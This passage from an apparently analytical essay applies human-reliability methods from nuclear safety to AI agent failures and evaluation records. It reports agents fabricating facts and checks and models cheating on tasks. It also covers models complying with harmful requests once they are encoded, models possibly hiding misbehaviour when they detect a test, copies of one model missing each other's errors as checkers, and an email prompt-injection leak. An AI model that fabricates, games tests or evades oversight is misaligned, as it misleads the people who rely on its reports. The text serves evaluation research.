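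Shared mistakes also weaken checking. If an agent errs on 10 percent of tasks and an independent checker misses 10 percent of those errors, errors get through on 1 percent of tasks. If the checker is a copy of the agent that misses 80 percent of them, that rises to 8 percent. Similarly, identical pumps can all fail for the same reason, so risk analysts estimate the probability of a common failure separately. The same approach could work for copies of a model, but only if researchers record which errors the copies share.

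A change that a person would barely notice can also alter a model's behavior. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can influence how often models cheat. Ezell and colleagues cite models that refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when the user encodes it as a string of letters and numbers, and models that succeed at a task in English but fail at it in other languages. The IDHEAS factors cover poor instructions, but not differences between instructions that mean the same thing. Testers could run each task in several wordings and report the range of results, as they would for crews at different plants. This would at least show how much a failure rate depends on the wording.

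The five functions may not match what happens inside a model. Ezell and colleagues say they use their categories only to describe behavior and do not assume human-like cognition. Their categories run in a fixed order from observation to action, which a model may not follow internally. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always accurately describe how it reached an answer. For example, an agent may have processed a piece of evidence that it never mentions.

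Researchers can reduce this problem by testing each function separately. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) proposes measuring perception by how many relevant items a system finds and how many of its reports are correct, comprehension by whether its interpretation is correct, and anticipation by whether its forecasts are well calibrated. These tests treat the functions as kinds of task, so they don't require a model to have a separate faculty for each one.

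Some AI failures don't fit the functions even as descriptions of behavior. Wang and colleagues traced 25 of their 95 failures to fabrication, in which an agent asserted a fact it had never observed or claimed a check it had never made. Some agents passed placeholder text to a tool instead of a real access key or file path. Fabrication's share ranged from 7 percent of failures in one system, Magentic-One, to 39 percent in another. A human operator could invent a reading too, but IDHEAS has no obvious place for it, and classing these cases as failures of detection or understanding would hide the fabrication in more than a quarter of the failures. An AI version of the scheme should probably give fabrication its own category.

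The classifications by Wang and colleagues are uncertain. The team reports no figures for agreement between human annotators and expects a human check to change some of the error-type labels. In 52 of 88 runs, the step the team identified as the origin was within one step of the one human annotators had marked as decisive. Some disagreement was likely because the two labels mark slightly different things.

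The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. METR warns that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Nuclear crews also know when they are in a simulator, but the NRC compared their response times there with those in real tube ruptures and found similar averages. AI developers can similarly compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its ordinary use. This comparison would reveal a model that behaves well only in obvious tests, but not one that also hides its misbehavior in ordinary use.

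### What a useful record needs

Much of the IDHEAS-DATA format doesn't depend on how a model thinks. A record can list the model version, harness, exact instructions and available tools, and count honest successes, failures, cheating and platform faults separately. It should give the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs, so that readers don't mistake a hundred repetitions for a hundred independent tests. It should also include an uncertainty range that accounts for the repetition.

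Ezell and colleagues already recommend that incident reports include the exact model and system version, the settings and basic information about the tools, and that developers keep full activity logs for investigators. These records would supply most of the context, but not the number of similar uses that went well. For a weakness like EchoLeak, a developer could test an assistant on varied emails containing hidden instructions and publish how many led it to reveal data. Without releasing anyone's messages, the developer could also report how many suspicious emails the assistant handled in ordinary use, although this count would miss undetected attacks. Researchers who have the log can change a function label later, but they can't recover the number of attempts if nobody recorded it.
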